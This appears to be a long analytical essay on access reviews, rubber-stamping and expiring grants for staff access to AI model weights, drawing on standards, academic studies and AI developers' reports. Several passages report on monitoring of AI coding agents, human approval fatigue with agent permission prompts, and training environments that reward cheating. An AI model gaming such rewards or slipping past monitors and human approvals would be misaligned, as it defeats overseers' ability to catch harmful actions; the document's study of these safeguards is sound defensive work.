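The ISO control requires access reviews but leaves the details to the organization's own policy. A company can satisfy it by reviewing access to its most sensitive systems every quarter. The wording would also allow a policy of reviewing access every two years, though an auditor might object to that as poor risk management. Hicomply, a compliance vendor, says the accompanying guidance calls for updating access when someone's duties change and logging every change. AuditFront describes privilege creep as one of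 the most common audit findings, which suggests that some organizations have the control but don't follow it.

PCI DSS sets the firmest interval, a review every six months, which was optional until 31 March 2025 and is now compulsory. This rule, requirement 7.2.4, sets no deadline for removing access that a review rejects, although under a separate requirement, organizations must revoke departed staff's access immediately. For service accounts, requirement 7.2.5.1 lets the organization choose the interval based on its own risk analysis. Because the standard protects card data, an AI developer that takes card payments may have to follow it for its payment systems, but it does not require the developer to review who can copy a model's weights.

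SOC 2 is the least specific of the four. AICPA's *Get mappings relevant to the trust services criteria* (2020) calls the criteria outcome-based, meaning auditors use them to judge whether controls give reasonable assurance of meeting management's objectives. Criterion CC6.2 covers access and, as quoted in KirkpatrickPrice's *Common Criteria 6.3*, begins with registering and authorizing new users before they receive credentials. Compliance specialists also connect it with periodic review. myctrl.tools' *CC6.2*, a cross-reference between standards, pairs the criterion with a control that the site's *IAC-17* describes as a periodic check of privileges held by people and service accounts.

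### What documents about AI add

Documents written for AI developers concentrate on protecting weights. The evaluation organization METR drew on the safety and security chapter of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to write a sample policy for an imaginary developer, the *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). Its summary of security measures for unreleased weights includes encryption, limits on unmonitored internal access, and protection against insider threats, but gives no interval for rechecking who has access. The Code itself may set one, since its security appendix is more detailed than this summary.

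METR's example also has the developer run a light evaluation of a model before giving new teams access to it. Its list of occasions for an evaluation doesn't include a team finishing with the model. This is understandable, since the evaluation concerns what the model can do, but it means the example has no formal step marking the end of a team's access.

The RAND Corporation's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* is the other common reference. Hurel and colleagues cite it for dozens of ways to attack weights. METR requires one of the report's security levels, SL3, before the imaginary company develops a model with certain hacking abilities. The goal of SL3 is to prevent theft by most malicious attackers. A goal like this doesn't by itself determine how often anyone should review the list of people with access, although leaving many former project members on the list would make the goal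 harder to reach.

### What Anthropic's alignment implies

In its February risk report, Anthropic writes that it has "attempted to broadly align" its security programme with SOC 2 Type 2, ISO 27001 and another ISO standard, and has extended them to cover risks to model weights. A SOC 2 Type 2 report covers how controls worked over a period, while a Type 1 report covers their design at one point in time.

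The statement makes it likely that Anthropic reviews some staff access in some form, because the ISO control requires it, but it doesn't establish that the reviews cover unreleased models. SOC 2 concerns systems that a company uses to provide products or services, across the whole organization or in one part of it, and a model that only staff can query is not yet a product. The model may still run on the same machines and use the same login system as released models, in which case a review of access to those systems would cover part of the access to the model. That review could easily miss permission to query a version with reduced safeguards.

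None of the ten security controls that Anthropic lists is a periodic access review. The closest is the rule that a second employee must approve requests for access to model weights, but it applies when access begins and doesn't require anyone to check months later whether the access is still needed. The list isn't good evidence that Anthropic doesn't do reviews, because Anthropic calls these its notable controls, which may not be all of them, and it removed some details about the approval rule for safety reasons.

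Even with a certificate, an outsider would still need to know which systems the audit covered, how often reviewers checked model access, and how many permissions they removed.

### Measuring whether the decisions were right

Organizations often report the completion rate, which is the share of items that received a decision by the deadline. Auditors like it because they can check it by counting. But two managers can both reach 100 per cent with very different results. Suppose each reviews 100 grants, of which 30 are stale. One approves everything in four minutes. The other spends an afternoon and removes 27 of the stale grants, along with two that people still need.

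The revocation rate is the share of reviewed grants that the review removes. It is zero for the first manager and 29 per cent for the second. A low rate is not always bad, because a team whose access was tidied last month may have little to remove. Nor does a high rate show that the review removed the right grants. A manager who removed 29 grants at random would match the careful manager's rate, but only about nine of those grants would be stale. Recording how many people successfully ask for their access back within, say, a month helps to identify mistaken removals, though it misses people who don't notice the loss until later.

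The time between rejecting a grant and removing the access shows whether the review changed anything. The organizers should measure it from the live system, because the date on a closed ticket only records when an administrator said he had finished. The median time can miss removals that never happen. If 35 of 40 removals take two days and the other five never happen, the median is still two days. Counting the rejected grants still in force after a month would reveal those five.

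Neither measure shows how many stale grants the reviewers wrongly approved. To estimate that, the organizers can add entries to the review that they know are wrong and count how many the reviewers reject. For example, they might list a real employee as still able to copy the weights of a model she stopped working on last year. They should put the false entry only in the review list, so that nobody receives real access. False entries also need to look like ordinary stale grants, since reviewers would probably notice an employee who doesn't exist.

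Anthropic already uses planted cases to test a different kind of reviewer, an AI model that checks its coding agents for harmful actions. The monitor caught 91 per cent of 187 artificial records containing subtle attacks. It caught all 37 in a set of simpler attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, which illustrates how much the result can depend on the difficulty of the planted cases. Anthropic could test the people who review access the same way, but no AI developer appears to have published results from such a test.

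A catch rate also allows a rough estimate of how many stale grants a review missed. Suppose reviewers reject 14 of 20 planted errors, or 70 per cent, and correctly remove 210 real stale grants. If the planted errors were as hard to spot as the real ones, there were about 300 stale grants to begin with, and about 90 remain. But because 20 is a small sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 46 to 88 per cent, so between roughly 30 and 250 stale grants could remain. A developer would have to plant more errors or combine the results of several reviews to get an estimate precise enough to be useful.

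## Why reviewers come to approve almost everything

Reviewers in real organizations seem to remove much less access than they should. *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues, 2024) cites a case study from *Monitoring Access Reviews by Crowd Labelling* (Groll, Kern and colleagues, 2021) in which reviewers revoked 1.2 per cent of the grants they reviewed. Baumer's team also asked ten specialists how much access in medium and large organizations is unneeded, and the average answer was 22.8 per cent. If that were true of the organization in the case study, its reviewers revoked at most one in 19 unneeded grants. The 22.8 per cent is only an opinion, and six of the ten specialists were consultants in the field, but even a much lower figure would be well above the 1.2 per cent revoked.

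Rubber-stamping means approving items in a review without judging them. An experiment by the same team shows that it isn't inevitable. The researchers gave 102 students, mostly of business informatics and IT security, a list of 160 permissions in an invented marketing department and a page describing what each of its three teams did. Half the permissions were unneeded, and the page contained enough information to identify them. A third of the students saw the list with no answers filled in. The paper's averages imply that these students removed about 60 of the 80 unneeded permissions, along with about eight that people still needed.

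Unlike the students, a manager in a real review often has a long list, no description of everyone's job, and colleagues who would be angry about a mistake. The comparison is imperfect, because half the entries on the students' list were wrong and they did the task only once, but it suggests that the circumstances of the review explain much of the difference.

### Too many items and too little information

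The most obvious problem is the number of items. Baumer and colleagues write that a large organization may need hundreds of reviewers for a six-figure number of permissions, and that it may not finish one review before the next begins. If 200 reviewers split 100,000 grants evenly, each has 500. The students who started with a blank list took about ten seconds an item, and at that pace each reviewer would finish in about 80 minutes. If a reviewer had to spend five minutes finding out what each permission is for, the review would take about 42 hours, which managers are unlikely to spend twice a year.

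Reviewers often can't work out what a permission allows from its name. A line manager who sees that a researcher belongs to "ckpt-shared-rw-03" (an invented example) can't tell that the group lets her change the weights of an unreleased model. The manager can then judge only by how often grants are stale in general, and since most grants are needed, approval is the better guess.

Even with clearer names, a reviewer wouldn't know what the holder does now, and the model's owner may not know either. Temporary arrangements make this harder, because someone covering for a colleague on leave may need access unrelated to her own job.

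In *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) interviewed people about access reviews and found similar problems, including scale, technical complexity, the frequency of reviews, human error and exceptional cases. They concluded that a reviewer needs to understand the users, their jobs, their access rights and the history of that access. They then designed an interface called AuthzMap to present this information and compared it with two existing review systems in a study with several hundred participants. People worked faster with AuthzMap in five of seven tasks, but they were more accurate in only one and less accurate in another.

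This experiment is closer to an access review at an AI developer than most of the other evidence, because its participants were doing the same kind of work. It suggests that a better display mainly saves time, which helps with a long list. But an experiment has to give participants the facts they need, and in a real review nobody may have recorded those facts.

### When removing access pays for the reviewer

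Reviewers face the same one-sided blame as the administrators who remove access. Baumer and colleagues add that a reviewer who approves a grant by mistake shares responsibility with everyone who approved it earlier, while a reviewer who removes access by mistake is responsible alone. Reviewers therefore have to be surer before they remove access than before they approve it.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a chance *q* that the holder no longer needs a grant. Let *B* be what it costs the reviewer personally to block real work by removing a needed grant, and let *H* be the reviewer's own expected cost of leaving a stale grant in place. Removing the grant has an expected cost of (1 − *q*)*B*, because it causes trouble only if the holder needs it. Keeping it has an expected cost of *qH*. Removal is therefore the cheaper choice for the reviewer only when *qH* is greater than (1 − *q*)*B*,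 which rearranges to

*q* > *B*/(*B* + *H*).

*H* is usually small because the particular grant has to contribute to a breach, someone has to trace the breach to that grant, and the company has to blame this reviewer. If *B* is 1 and *H* is 0.01, the reviewer must be 99 per cent sure before removing anything. The table gives the threshold for other invented values.

| Cost of blocking real work (*B*) | Expected cost of leaving a stale grant (*H*) | Certainty needed to remove |
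|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 1 | 0.1 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| 1 | 5 | 17% |

The last row could describe harm to the company instead of harm to the reviewer. If leaving a former project member able to copy a new model's weights does the company five times as much harm, on average, as interrupting someone's work, the company should want that access removed whenever the chance that it is stale exceeds 17 per cent. The reviewer who decides on the company's behalf may still keep the access until that chance reaches 99 per cent.

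The same numbers explain why a reviewer may not look into an item at all. Suppose she would spend an hour on apologies and repairs after a mistaken removal, so *B* is 60 minutes and *H* is 36 seconds. If 22.8 per cent of grants are stale and she knows nothing else about this one, she will approve it, with an expected loss to herself of 0.228 × 36, or about eight seconds. Even an investigation that always gave the right answer would be worth only about eight seconds of her time.

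Real reviewers are less selfish than this. One specialist told Baumer's team that decision-makers "actually want to decide diligently but are hindered by" the scale of the review. A reviewer who cares about security has a higher *H* than one who worries only about blame. But a conscientious manager with 500 lines to check still has to decide where to spend her time, and the complaints she receives will all be about removals.

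Blame is also only part of the explanation. The students in Baumer's experiment had nobody to fear, yet those who started with a blank list still accepted 57.8 per cent of the permissions when only half were right. The researchers suggest that people generally prefer to leave things as they are. The effect was mild, though, and far short of the near-total approval in the case study.

### Repetition and rare targets

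People are more likely to miss things they seldom find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), using pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed about 7 per cent of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and about 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

Access reviewers read lines of text rather than search pictures, so the percentages won't apply directly. Stale grants may not be rare either, if the specialists' estimate is roughly right, but the most dangerous ones probably are. A manager may review 500 entries of which only one lets someone copy the weights of the company's newest model, and most of the entries she sees before it will be harmless.

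Anthropic has published a more direct test of repeated approvals. Claude Code, its AI coding agent, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these prompts. The newsletter Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* quotes an earlier Anthropic figure of 93 per cent. Most commands are presumably safe, so users could be right to approve so many.

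To find out what people miss, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. They caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so a bad approval would not have harmed them, and people with something to lose might do better. Anthropic also published the test to justify replacing most of these prompts with an automated check. The fall in the catch rate over the session is probably more relevant to access reviews than the overall rate, since a reviewer also makes dozens of similar decisions in a sitting. The post doesn't explain how Anthropic chose when to show the dangerous prompt, so some of the fall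 could reflect differences between testers.

In its February risk report, Anthropic describes the same weakness among its own staff. Employees usually see a command from Claude Code before it runs, unless they have already allowed that type. Anthropic thinks this check is weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant to the task. It says the likely reason is that people aren't very cautious, because nearly all such checks find nothing malicious. This is Anthropic's judgement rather than a measurement, but the later experiment fits it well.

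The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, and the user knows what she wanted. She also loses little by rejecting it, because she can ask for a better one. Plans may need rejecting more often than commands do, so the comparison isn't proof, but it fits the idea that people judge more carefully when they understand the item and can safely say no.

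### Does approval rise through habit or justified trust?

A reviewer who approves more over time may have become careless, or may have learned that the items are usually good. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations using 11,429 reviews of code changes proposed by AI agents. The reviews were made over about seven months by 400 people on the code-sharing site GitHub, each of whom had reviewed at least ten such changes.

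The researchers divided each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. Approval rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half to 36.8 per cent in the later one. The paper gives more prominence to a rise of 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenths of reviewers' experience. The smaller rise is safer evidence because it compares each person's earlier and later reviews, while the last tenth may contain a larger share of people who review a great deal. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent between the first and last tenths.

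Several checks suggest that reviewers approved more out of habit. Approval rates followed a person's experience more closely than the calendar date, which makes a general improvement in the agents' code a less likely cause. The typical size of the changes stayed about the same. People whose approval rate rose the most also tended to reduce their comments the most. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

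The paper concludes that habituation under a growing workload is the best explanation, but the evidence doesn't settle it. A reviewer with good reason to trust an agent would also approve more of its code, comment on it less and treat human code differently. Some of the drop in comments would follow from the rise in approvals, because approved changes need fewer comments. The paper acknowledges that it has no measure of whether the code got better, which is needed to tell habituation from justified trust.

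Access reviewers have less reason than code reviewers to become trusting, because someone who approves a stale grant will probably never find out, whereas bad code may fail a week after it is approved. An access reviewer who hasn't heard of a problem after four reviews has learned very little about whether his approvals were right. Approval rates could still rise for a good reason if each review removed a large part of the surplus access, leaving less for later reviews to remove.

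### When reviewers dismiss correct warnings

People who review AI training have made a similar mistake even after an automated warning. Developers train models on many reinforcement learning environments, which are tasks with an automatic score. Some are faulty and reward cheating. In its August post on alignment and security, Anthropic says that by spring 2026 it was producing environments faster than it could vet them. Automated monitors flagged the suspicious ones, and a person had to decide about each.

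In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use, for problems ranging from cheating to broken tasks, and put them back only after someone had fixed them. It also says human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer. Anthropic doesn't say when or how often this happened. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

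The post doesn't explain why the reviewers got it wrong. Their incentives may have resembled those of an access reviewer, since upholding a flag removes an environment from a training run that someone is waiting for, while dismissing it causes no immediate trouble. The monitors may also have raised so many false alarms that reviewers stopped believing them, and Anthropic says it wants to make the monitors more precise. Because these reviewers were judging software rather than colleagues, the case is evidence about pressure and workload at an AI developer, but only weak evidence about how its staff review access.

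### What might make reviews work better

The easiest information to add to each line is when the holder last used the permission. Suppose 22.8 per cent of grants are stale, and that 90 per cent of the stale grants and 10 per cent of the needed ones have gone unused for three months. The chance that an unused grant is stale is then 0.228 × 0.9 divided by (0.228 × 0.9 + 0.772 × 0.1), or 73 per cent. For a grant used in that time, it is 3 per cent. Reviewers can therefore focus on the unused grants. But a reviewer who faces one-sided blame would still approve them, because 73 per cent is well below the 99 per cent certainty that reviewer would need before revoking a grant.

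Usage data can also mislead reviewers. An engineer may need emergency access that she hasn't used for a year, and an old script may keep using a permission after its project has ended. Someone who copies weights for their own purposes will appear in the data as an active user.

Reviewing permissions in smaller batches addresses the loss of attention over a long session. In Baumer's experiment, students who took longer also reported more frustration. The researchers recommend dividing a review into meaningful groups, such as one application or all the most sensitive permissions. Oracle sells software that supplements periodic reviews with small ones triggered by particular events. For an AI developer, reviewing the 12 people who can copy one model's weights would probably work better than reviewing a list of 500 mixed permissions.

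The objection to small reviews is that they have to come more often, and people interviewed by Jaferian and colleagues already complained about frequency. A specialist in Baumer's study said that some colleagues set up filters for the reminder emails and never look at them again. Similarly, by Anthropic's count, 62 per cent of Claude Code users have either used a mode that skips permission prompts or turned off the prompts for shell commands. An organization that reviews the most dangerous permissions every month should probably review ordinary ones less often to compensate.

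A stricter version limits how much one person may approve. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) proposes this for people who check data-sharing rules drafted by AI agents. Each approver could act on only so many flagged changes in a given period. The rest would wait, and the organization would publish the length of the queue so that overload became visible. The paper doesn't test whether people judge better under the limit. The limit also fits access reviews less well, because a grant still works while it waits for review, whereas a drafted rule has no effect until it is approved. With a long queue, a stale grant could last for months.

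Planted errors can also discourage careless approval, if reviewers know that the list contains false entries and that someone will ask them about any they miss. Suppose one in ten of the stale-looking entries is a plant, and missing a plant is as bad for the reviewer as wrongly blocking someone's work. The expected loss from approving such an entry rises from 0.01 to about 0.11, and the threshold for removing access falls from 99 to about 90 per cent, which is a fairly small change. A heavier penalty would lower the threshold further, but it might also lead reviewers to remove anything doubtful, and senior staff may resent being tested.

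Yu and colleagues suggest rotating code reviewers and having a second person check long runs of approvals. Checking the runs would transfer easily to access reviews. Rotation is more doubtful, because a new reviewer knows even less about what the holder does. Asking for a written reason takes little effort but is easy to evade. A specialist at an insurance company told Baumer's team that the company had once required a note on every permission, and one reviewer filled in question marks each time.

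Microsoft's *Review access to groups and applications in access reviews* explains that administrators can deal with reviewers who ignore requests by having the software remove access for everyone left unreviewed. Under the software company GitLab's *Access Review Procedure*, a reviewer or system owner who doubts that someone needs a permission has seven days to check with that person's manager. If they can't agree in that time, GitLab removes the access. When the risk is too high to wait, it removes the access immediately and the person has to request it again.

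Revoking access when a reviewer doesn't respond could easily produce more rubber-stamping. Because a missed review would interrupt people's work, a busy manager's safest response is to approve the whole list. Fewer items then go unanswered, but the decisions don't improve. The rule seems most useful for permissions that few people hold, where a system owner would notice a blanket approval.

Baumer's experiment gives a rough idea of what happens when removal is the easier option. Students who saw "reject" already selected for every permission revoked 77 on average, compared with 68 for those who started with a blank list. The researchers found no significant difference in the overall quality of the two groups' decisions. Preselecting "reject" is different from removing access when a reviewer doesn't respond, but in both cases more removals may include more mistakes.

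Quick restoration would make those mistakes less serious. If a researcher can get her access back in ten minutes, the reviewer has less to apologize for. Reducing *B* from 1 to 0.1 lowers the threshold from 99 to 91 per cent. Making *H* ten times larger would have the same effect but is probably harder. Doing both lowers the threshold to 50 per cent. But restoration has to be fast without being automatic, or stale grants will return as easily as needed ones.

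Automated recommendations reduce reviewers' work the most. Software can use the holder's team, her recent use and her colleagues' access to suggest whether to keep each permission. The specialists in Baumer's study feared that reviewers would simply copy the suggestions, so one error in the software would affect a whole review.

The experiment offers some reassurance that reviewers don't follow suggestions blindly. The researchers regrouped the students' decisions to imitate a tool whose suggestions were always right and one whose suggestions were always wrong. Of the permissions that students kept, 17.8 per cent were unneeded with correct suggestions and 23.8 per cent with wrong ones, so the suggestions influenced the students but didn't dictate their decisions. However, no student received either mixture of suggestions. Each saw the same answer selected on every line, and anyone could tell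 that it wasn't advice about a particular permission. Real recommendations that had been right 50 times in a row would be more persuasive.

Anthropic's test gives some support for letting software decide more and people less. The automated check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It stopped 800 that a person had approved, while people stopped only six that it had let through. But the published comparison doesn't include how many harmless commands the check would have blocked, and *B* depends on that number. Unlike a dangerous command, which looks dangerous on its face, a stale grant can look exactly like a needed one. Software that learned from past access reviews would also learn to recommend approving nearly everything if managers had done so.

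The dismissed training environments show that people can also make the opposite error and overrule a correct recommendation. One compromise is to let software remove low-risk access when the evidence is strong, but require a second person to agree before anyone can dismiss its warning about a dangerous permission. That would focus human attention on a few cases, but it would depend on the company having labelled dangerous permissions correctly.

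### When approving nearly everything is correct

A manager who approves 99 per cent of a list may be right, because a stable team or a recent clean-up can leave little to remove. A reviewer who felt obliged to remove something might take away permissions that people need every day. Even the 1.2 per cent in the case study is alarming only if the specialists' estimate roughly applied to that organization.

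The time a reviewer takes is weak evidence of how good the review was. Across all the students in Baumer's experiment, time had no significant relation to quality, although the six who finished in six minutes or less did noticeably worse. Asking reviewers how well they did is surprisingly informative, since the students' own ratings matched their accuracy fairly well (a rank correlation of about 0.6). Managers may be less frank, though, if they know an auditor might see their answers.

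A better test compares people who have changed projects since the last review with people who haven't. Reviewers who are paying attention should remove a larger share of access from the people who moved. If they remove 1 per cent from both groups, either they aren't judging the items or they don't know who has moved. The company can ask them which it is.

Rechecking a random sample of approved grants would give the most direct evidence of whether a high approval rate is justified. Suppose reviewers approved 2,000 grants, and someone who knows the projects examines 100 of them closely. If two are stale, the stale share of all approved grants is likely between about 0.2 and 7 per cent, and the high approval rate was mostly justified. If 20 are stale, the share is likely between about 13 and 29 per cent, and the reviewers missed hundreds. The second reviewer has to talk to the holder or her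 project lead, because someone working from the same list and the same unhelpful names as the first reviewer will probably approve the same grants.

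## How time-limited grants and automatic expiry work

Reviewers seldom remove access, so a company can give each grant an end date. If everyone forgets about a grant, it expires, so the typical mistake is cutting off someone who still needs access for their work.

Expiry also lets the holder, who knows her own work best, decide first whether she still needs access, because she has to ask for more time. She may ask for time she doesn't need, but she has to give a reason under her own name, whereas standing access continues without anyone claiming to need it.

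### One grant from request to expiry

During launch week, the hypothetical researcher received permission to run training jobs on the reduced-safeguard version of model X, and she still had that permission months later. With a time-limited grant, the same episode might go like this.

| Time | Event | Log entry |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 1 June, 10:05 | She requests the permission until 8 June | permission, model, reason, end date |
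| 10:40 | The model's owner approves | approver, time |
| 10:41 | The permission becomes active | start and end times |
| Friday 5 June, 10:00 | She and the project lead get a warning by email | recipients |
| 15:30 | A test has failed, so she asks for four more days | new reason, new end date |
| 16:10 | The owner approves the renewal | approver, number of renewals so far |
| Friday 12 June, 17:00 | The permission ends | end time, jobs and sessions stopped |

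Her reason on 1 June might be "repeat the refusal test before launch". Anyone who reads it in July can check whether the launch has happened. A reason such as "research" would give them nothing to check.

A rule can approve simple requests automatically. For example, a company could give every member of a project 90 days of query access to that project's model. This works if the project's member list is accurate and the permission isn't very dangerous. A person should decide when the answer depends on information that isn't in any database, such as whether a test needs a model with its refusals removed.

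Systems commonly end a permission in one of two ways. The system can store the end time with the grant and check it whenever the holder tries to use the permission, or a scheduled program can delete the permission at the end time. The first method is safer, because if the scheduled program crashes, access continues, possibly unnoticed. Older systems often have no field for an end date, which leaves the scheduled program as the only option.

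The expiry warning has to leave enough time for a renewal. It should also go to the project lead, since the holder may be on leave. The company needs a rule for renewal requests that the approver hasn't answered by the end date. Cutting the holder off could stop urgent work, but extending her access until someone answers would give her standing access if the approver is slow. A single extension of two or three days is a reasonable compromise.

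A renewal should require a new reason, and the approver should see how many times the grant has already been renewed. Otherwise, approvers can end up granting renewals as automatically as reviewers approve existing access in a periodic review.

### OpenAI's AccessManager

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes a service much like this, called AccessManager, which OpenAI built to manage its researchers' and developers' access to internal systems. A policy for each resource determines who can approve requests, and OpenAI can make the policy strict or flexible. Access to storage that holds model weights needs approval from more than one person.

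At OpenAI, grants for sensitive resources expire after a set period, and a holder who doesn't renew goes back to having no special privileges. OpenAI says these controls reduce the risk of unauthorized access by staff and limit what an attacker gains by taking over an employee's account. It doesn't publish how long grants last. Weight storage is its only example of a sensitive resource, so it is unclear whether permission to query an unreleased model, or a version with reduced safeguards, also expires.

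OpenAI also uses AccessManager to help people find narrow roles, so that they don't request broad ones instead. A user searches for the resource she needs, and GPT-4 suggests roles that would give her access to it. She can reject a bad suggestion when she makes her request, and for some roles approvers also review the request.

This should help most in a company like the retail bank with 11,000 roles, where a suitable role may exist but nobody can find it. It can't help if nobody has created a narrow role. Searching by resource also doesn't specify what the user needs to do with it. A role that lets her read a folder and a role that also lets her change its contents would both match, and she might take the broader one to avoid asking again. OpenAI doesn't report how often people accept the suggestions or whether they now hold less access than before.

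OpenAI also writes that research sometimes requires exceptions, with other controls to compensate. It doesn't say whether the exceptions have end dates.

### Sessions, grants and eligibility

People often use "time-limited access" for three different limits.

| Limit | Usual length | What ends | How the person gets back in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session | minutes to hours | her current login | she logs in again |
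| Grant | days to months | her permission | she asks for a renewal |
| Eligibility | often unlimited | her right to request the permission or switch it on | someone makes her eligible again |

Anthropic's hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud users is a session limit, so it does nothing about access that an engineer no longer needs.

Eligibility matters most in just-in-time access, where a person switches on a permission for one task and loses it a few hours later. In Microsoft's tool for this, Privileged Identity Management, a person is "eligible" for a permission before switching it on and has an "active" permission afterwards. Suppose an engineer repairs the storage system that holds model weights and needs full access to it for about four hours a week. A thief with the engineer's login would have that access all week under a standing grant, but under just-in-time access the permission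 is active for only about four of the week's 168 hours, or 2.4 per cent of the time.

An engineer with just-in-time access can still switch on her permission whenever she likes, unless someone else has to approve it. Just-in-time access therefore protects better against a stolen login than against a dishonest employee. Its protection against theft is also weak if the thief can switch on the permission, so activation should require something the thief is unlikely to have, such as a physical security key.

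Counting only active permissions can make a company look safer than it is. If 200 people are eligible for permission to copy a model's weights and five have it switched on, the count is five, but 200 people could get access. Eligibility also accumulates like any other permission, because someone who changes teams can stay on the list of people who may request access.

Under the definitions in Anthropic's May 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards, an engineer who can request time-limited access but has no active grant is both a sophisticated insider and a basic insider. The report quotes the policy then in force, which counted anyone who can request such access as a sophisticated insider. But it also promised controls against basic insiders, meaning people with neither persistent nor time-limited access to systems that process weights. The February 2026 footnote defines only sophisticated insiders,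 so the standard's protections don't cover the threat from such an engineer. The policy already had the wording about requests in May 2025, so Anthropic did not widen the excluded group in 2026.

A company can reduce the number of people eligible to request access by giving eligibility an end date too, or by tying it to current project membership. Under the second option, an engineer who leaves the storage team would lose the right to request access as well as any active grant.

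Just-in-time access suits short, occasional tasks that need dangerous permissions, such as moving weights to a new cluster. For everyday querying, a grant that lasts as long as the project works better. If 40 researchers each had to switch on query access every working day, they would generate about 9,000 log entries a year, nearly all routine, and people would soon click through the request without thinking.

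Emergencies need a separate arrangement, often called break-glass access, which lets someone skip the normal approval and alerts others when this happens. The access should expire within hours. The university administrator ended emergency access by hand when he changed his keypad codes the next day.

### Time limits in formal models of access

In *TRBAC* (2001), short for temporal role-based access control, Bertino, Bonatti and Ferrari added time to the standard model of roles. People can use a role only while it is enabled, and an administrator writes rules that enable or disable it.

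Some rules follow a calendar. One could enable the role "evaluator of model X" from 9:00 to 18:00 on weekdays in June, with a matching rule to disable it at other times. Others, called triggers, respond to events and can include a delay. A trigger for launch week could look like this:

enable *launch-test* → disable *launch-test* after 7 days

Whenever someone enables the role, the trigger schedules its end, so nobody has to remember to disable it.

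Rules can conflict, so each has a priority. If one rule enables a role and another disables it at the same moment, the rule with the higher priority applies. If their priorities are equal, the role is disabled, which is the safer result for a forgotten permission.

Some combinations of triggers contradict each other. Suppose that enabling role A immediately enables role B, and enabling B immediately disables A. Enabling A would then cause A to be disabled, but if A stays off, nothing enables B, so nothing prevents A from coming on. Researchers have devised a check that rejects such sets of rules in advance and runs fast enough for large ones. A company that builds its expiry rules one exception at a time could create a similar contradiction by accident.

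The 2001 model mainly puts time limits on roles. It allows exceptions for individual users, but its basic rules don't set a separate end date for each member of a role, which most grants need. *A Generalized Temporal Role-Based Access Control Model* (Joshi, Bertino and colleagues, 2005) extends the model to also limit how long a person belongs to a role, how long the role carries a permission, and how long someone can keep the role active. The limit on membership corresponds roughly to the length of a grant, and the limit on activation to the length of a session.

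Both papers explain how to write such rules clearly and check them for contradictions. They provide no evidence about whether staff with expiring grants end up with less access.

### What expiry has to reach

When a grant ends, the record changes at once, but the holder may be able to continue for some time.

| What remains | How long it can last | How the company can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Cached token | until the token runs out, often about an hour | check current grants at every use |
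| Open session | until she logs out or reaches the session limit | log her out |
| Running job | until the job finishes | stop it or hand it to a colleague |
| Copy inside the company | until someone deletes it | find it and remove access to it |
| Copy outside the company | indefinitely | no reliable way |

A token is a small piece of signed data that a person's computer receives at login and presents to each service. Many services accept it without checking the person's current grants, because checking on every request takes time and would lock everyone out if the central system failed. Suppose a grant ends at 17:00, the query service updates its list of permitted users every 30 minutes, and tokens last an hour. If the last update was just before 17:00, the person could get a new token at 17:29 and use it until 18:29. A delay of about 90 minutes hardly matters for a month-long grant, but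 it is long compared with a two-hour one.

Access can continue in an open session after the grant expires. On Linux, the operating system most computing clusters run, a command window normally keeps the group memberships the user had when she logged in, so removing her from a group doesn't affect a window that is already open. A program that has opened a file can also usually keep reading it after an administrator changes the file's permissions. To end access, the company has to close the session as well as change the record.

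Running jobs are harder to handle because stopping them can be expensive. OpenAI manages its research workloads with Kubernetes, which assigns jobs to machines in a cluster. Kubernetes checks a person's permission when she submits a job, and the job then runs under a service account. If her permission ends, she can't start new jobs, but the current one keeps running and may continue to save altered checkpoints.

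Suppose a staff member's job uses 500 chips and saves a checkpoint every four hours. If her grant expires just before a save, stopping the job would waste 2,000 chip-hours. It is better to compare the job's expected finish with the grant's end date when she submits it, and ask her to renew first if the job would run past that date. If she has left the project by the time the grant ends, a colleague with a current grant can take over the job.

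Expiry doesn't remove copies of the weights. If the researcher copied them to her own drive on the second day, she still has them after her grant ends on the twelfth. Anthropic blocks writing weights to cloud storage outside its security perimeter, according to its February report, so any copies are more likely to stay where the company can find them. But a copy inside the perimeter has its own list of permitted users, which doesn't change when access to the original folder ends.

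The benefit of expiry therefore depends on the kind of access. When query access expires, the person keeps only the answers they have saved. When training access expires, they cannot start new jobs, but any checkpoints they have already changed remain. For access to weights, expiry helps only if nobody has misused the permission before the end date. That is still valuable, because most people with a forgotten permission have presumably never copied the weights, and anyone who steals their login later cannot use it to do so.

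### How long a grant should last

A grant can end when the project ends, after a maximum period that depends on how dangerous the permission is, or at whichever of these comes first. The following limits are invented examples.

| Permission | Maximum length | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Query an unreleased model | 90 days | many people need it every day, and the weights stay on the server |
| Run training jobs | 30 days | jobs can take weeks and can alter later models |
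| Query a reduced-safeguard model | 14 days | tests are usually short, and misuse could do serious harm |
| Copy weights | 8 hours | few tasks need it, and expiry can't undo a copy |

Shorter grants leave less surplus access but need more renewals. If a project is equally likely to end on any day of a grant, access outlasts the project by half the grant's length on average, which is 45 days for a 90-day grant and 7 days for a 14-day one. A researcher on a 120-day project would have to renew a 90-day grant once and a 14-day grant eight times.

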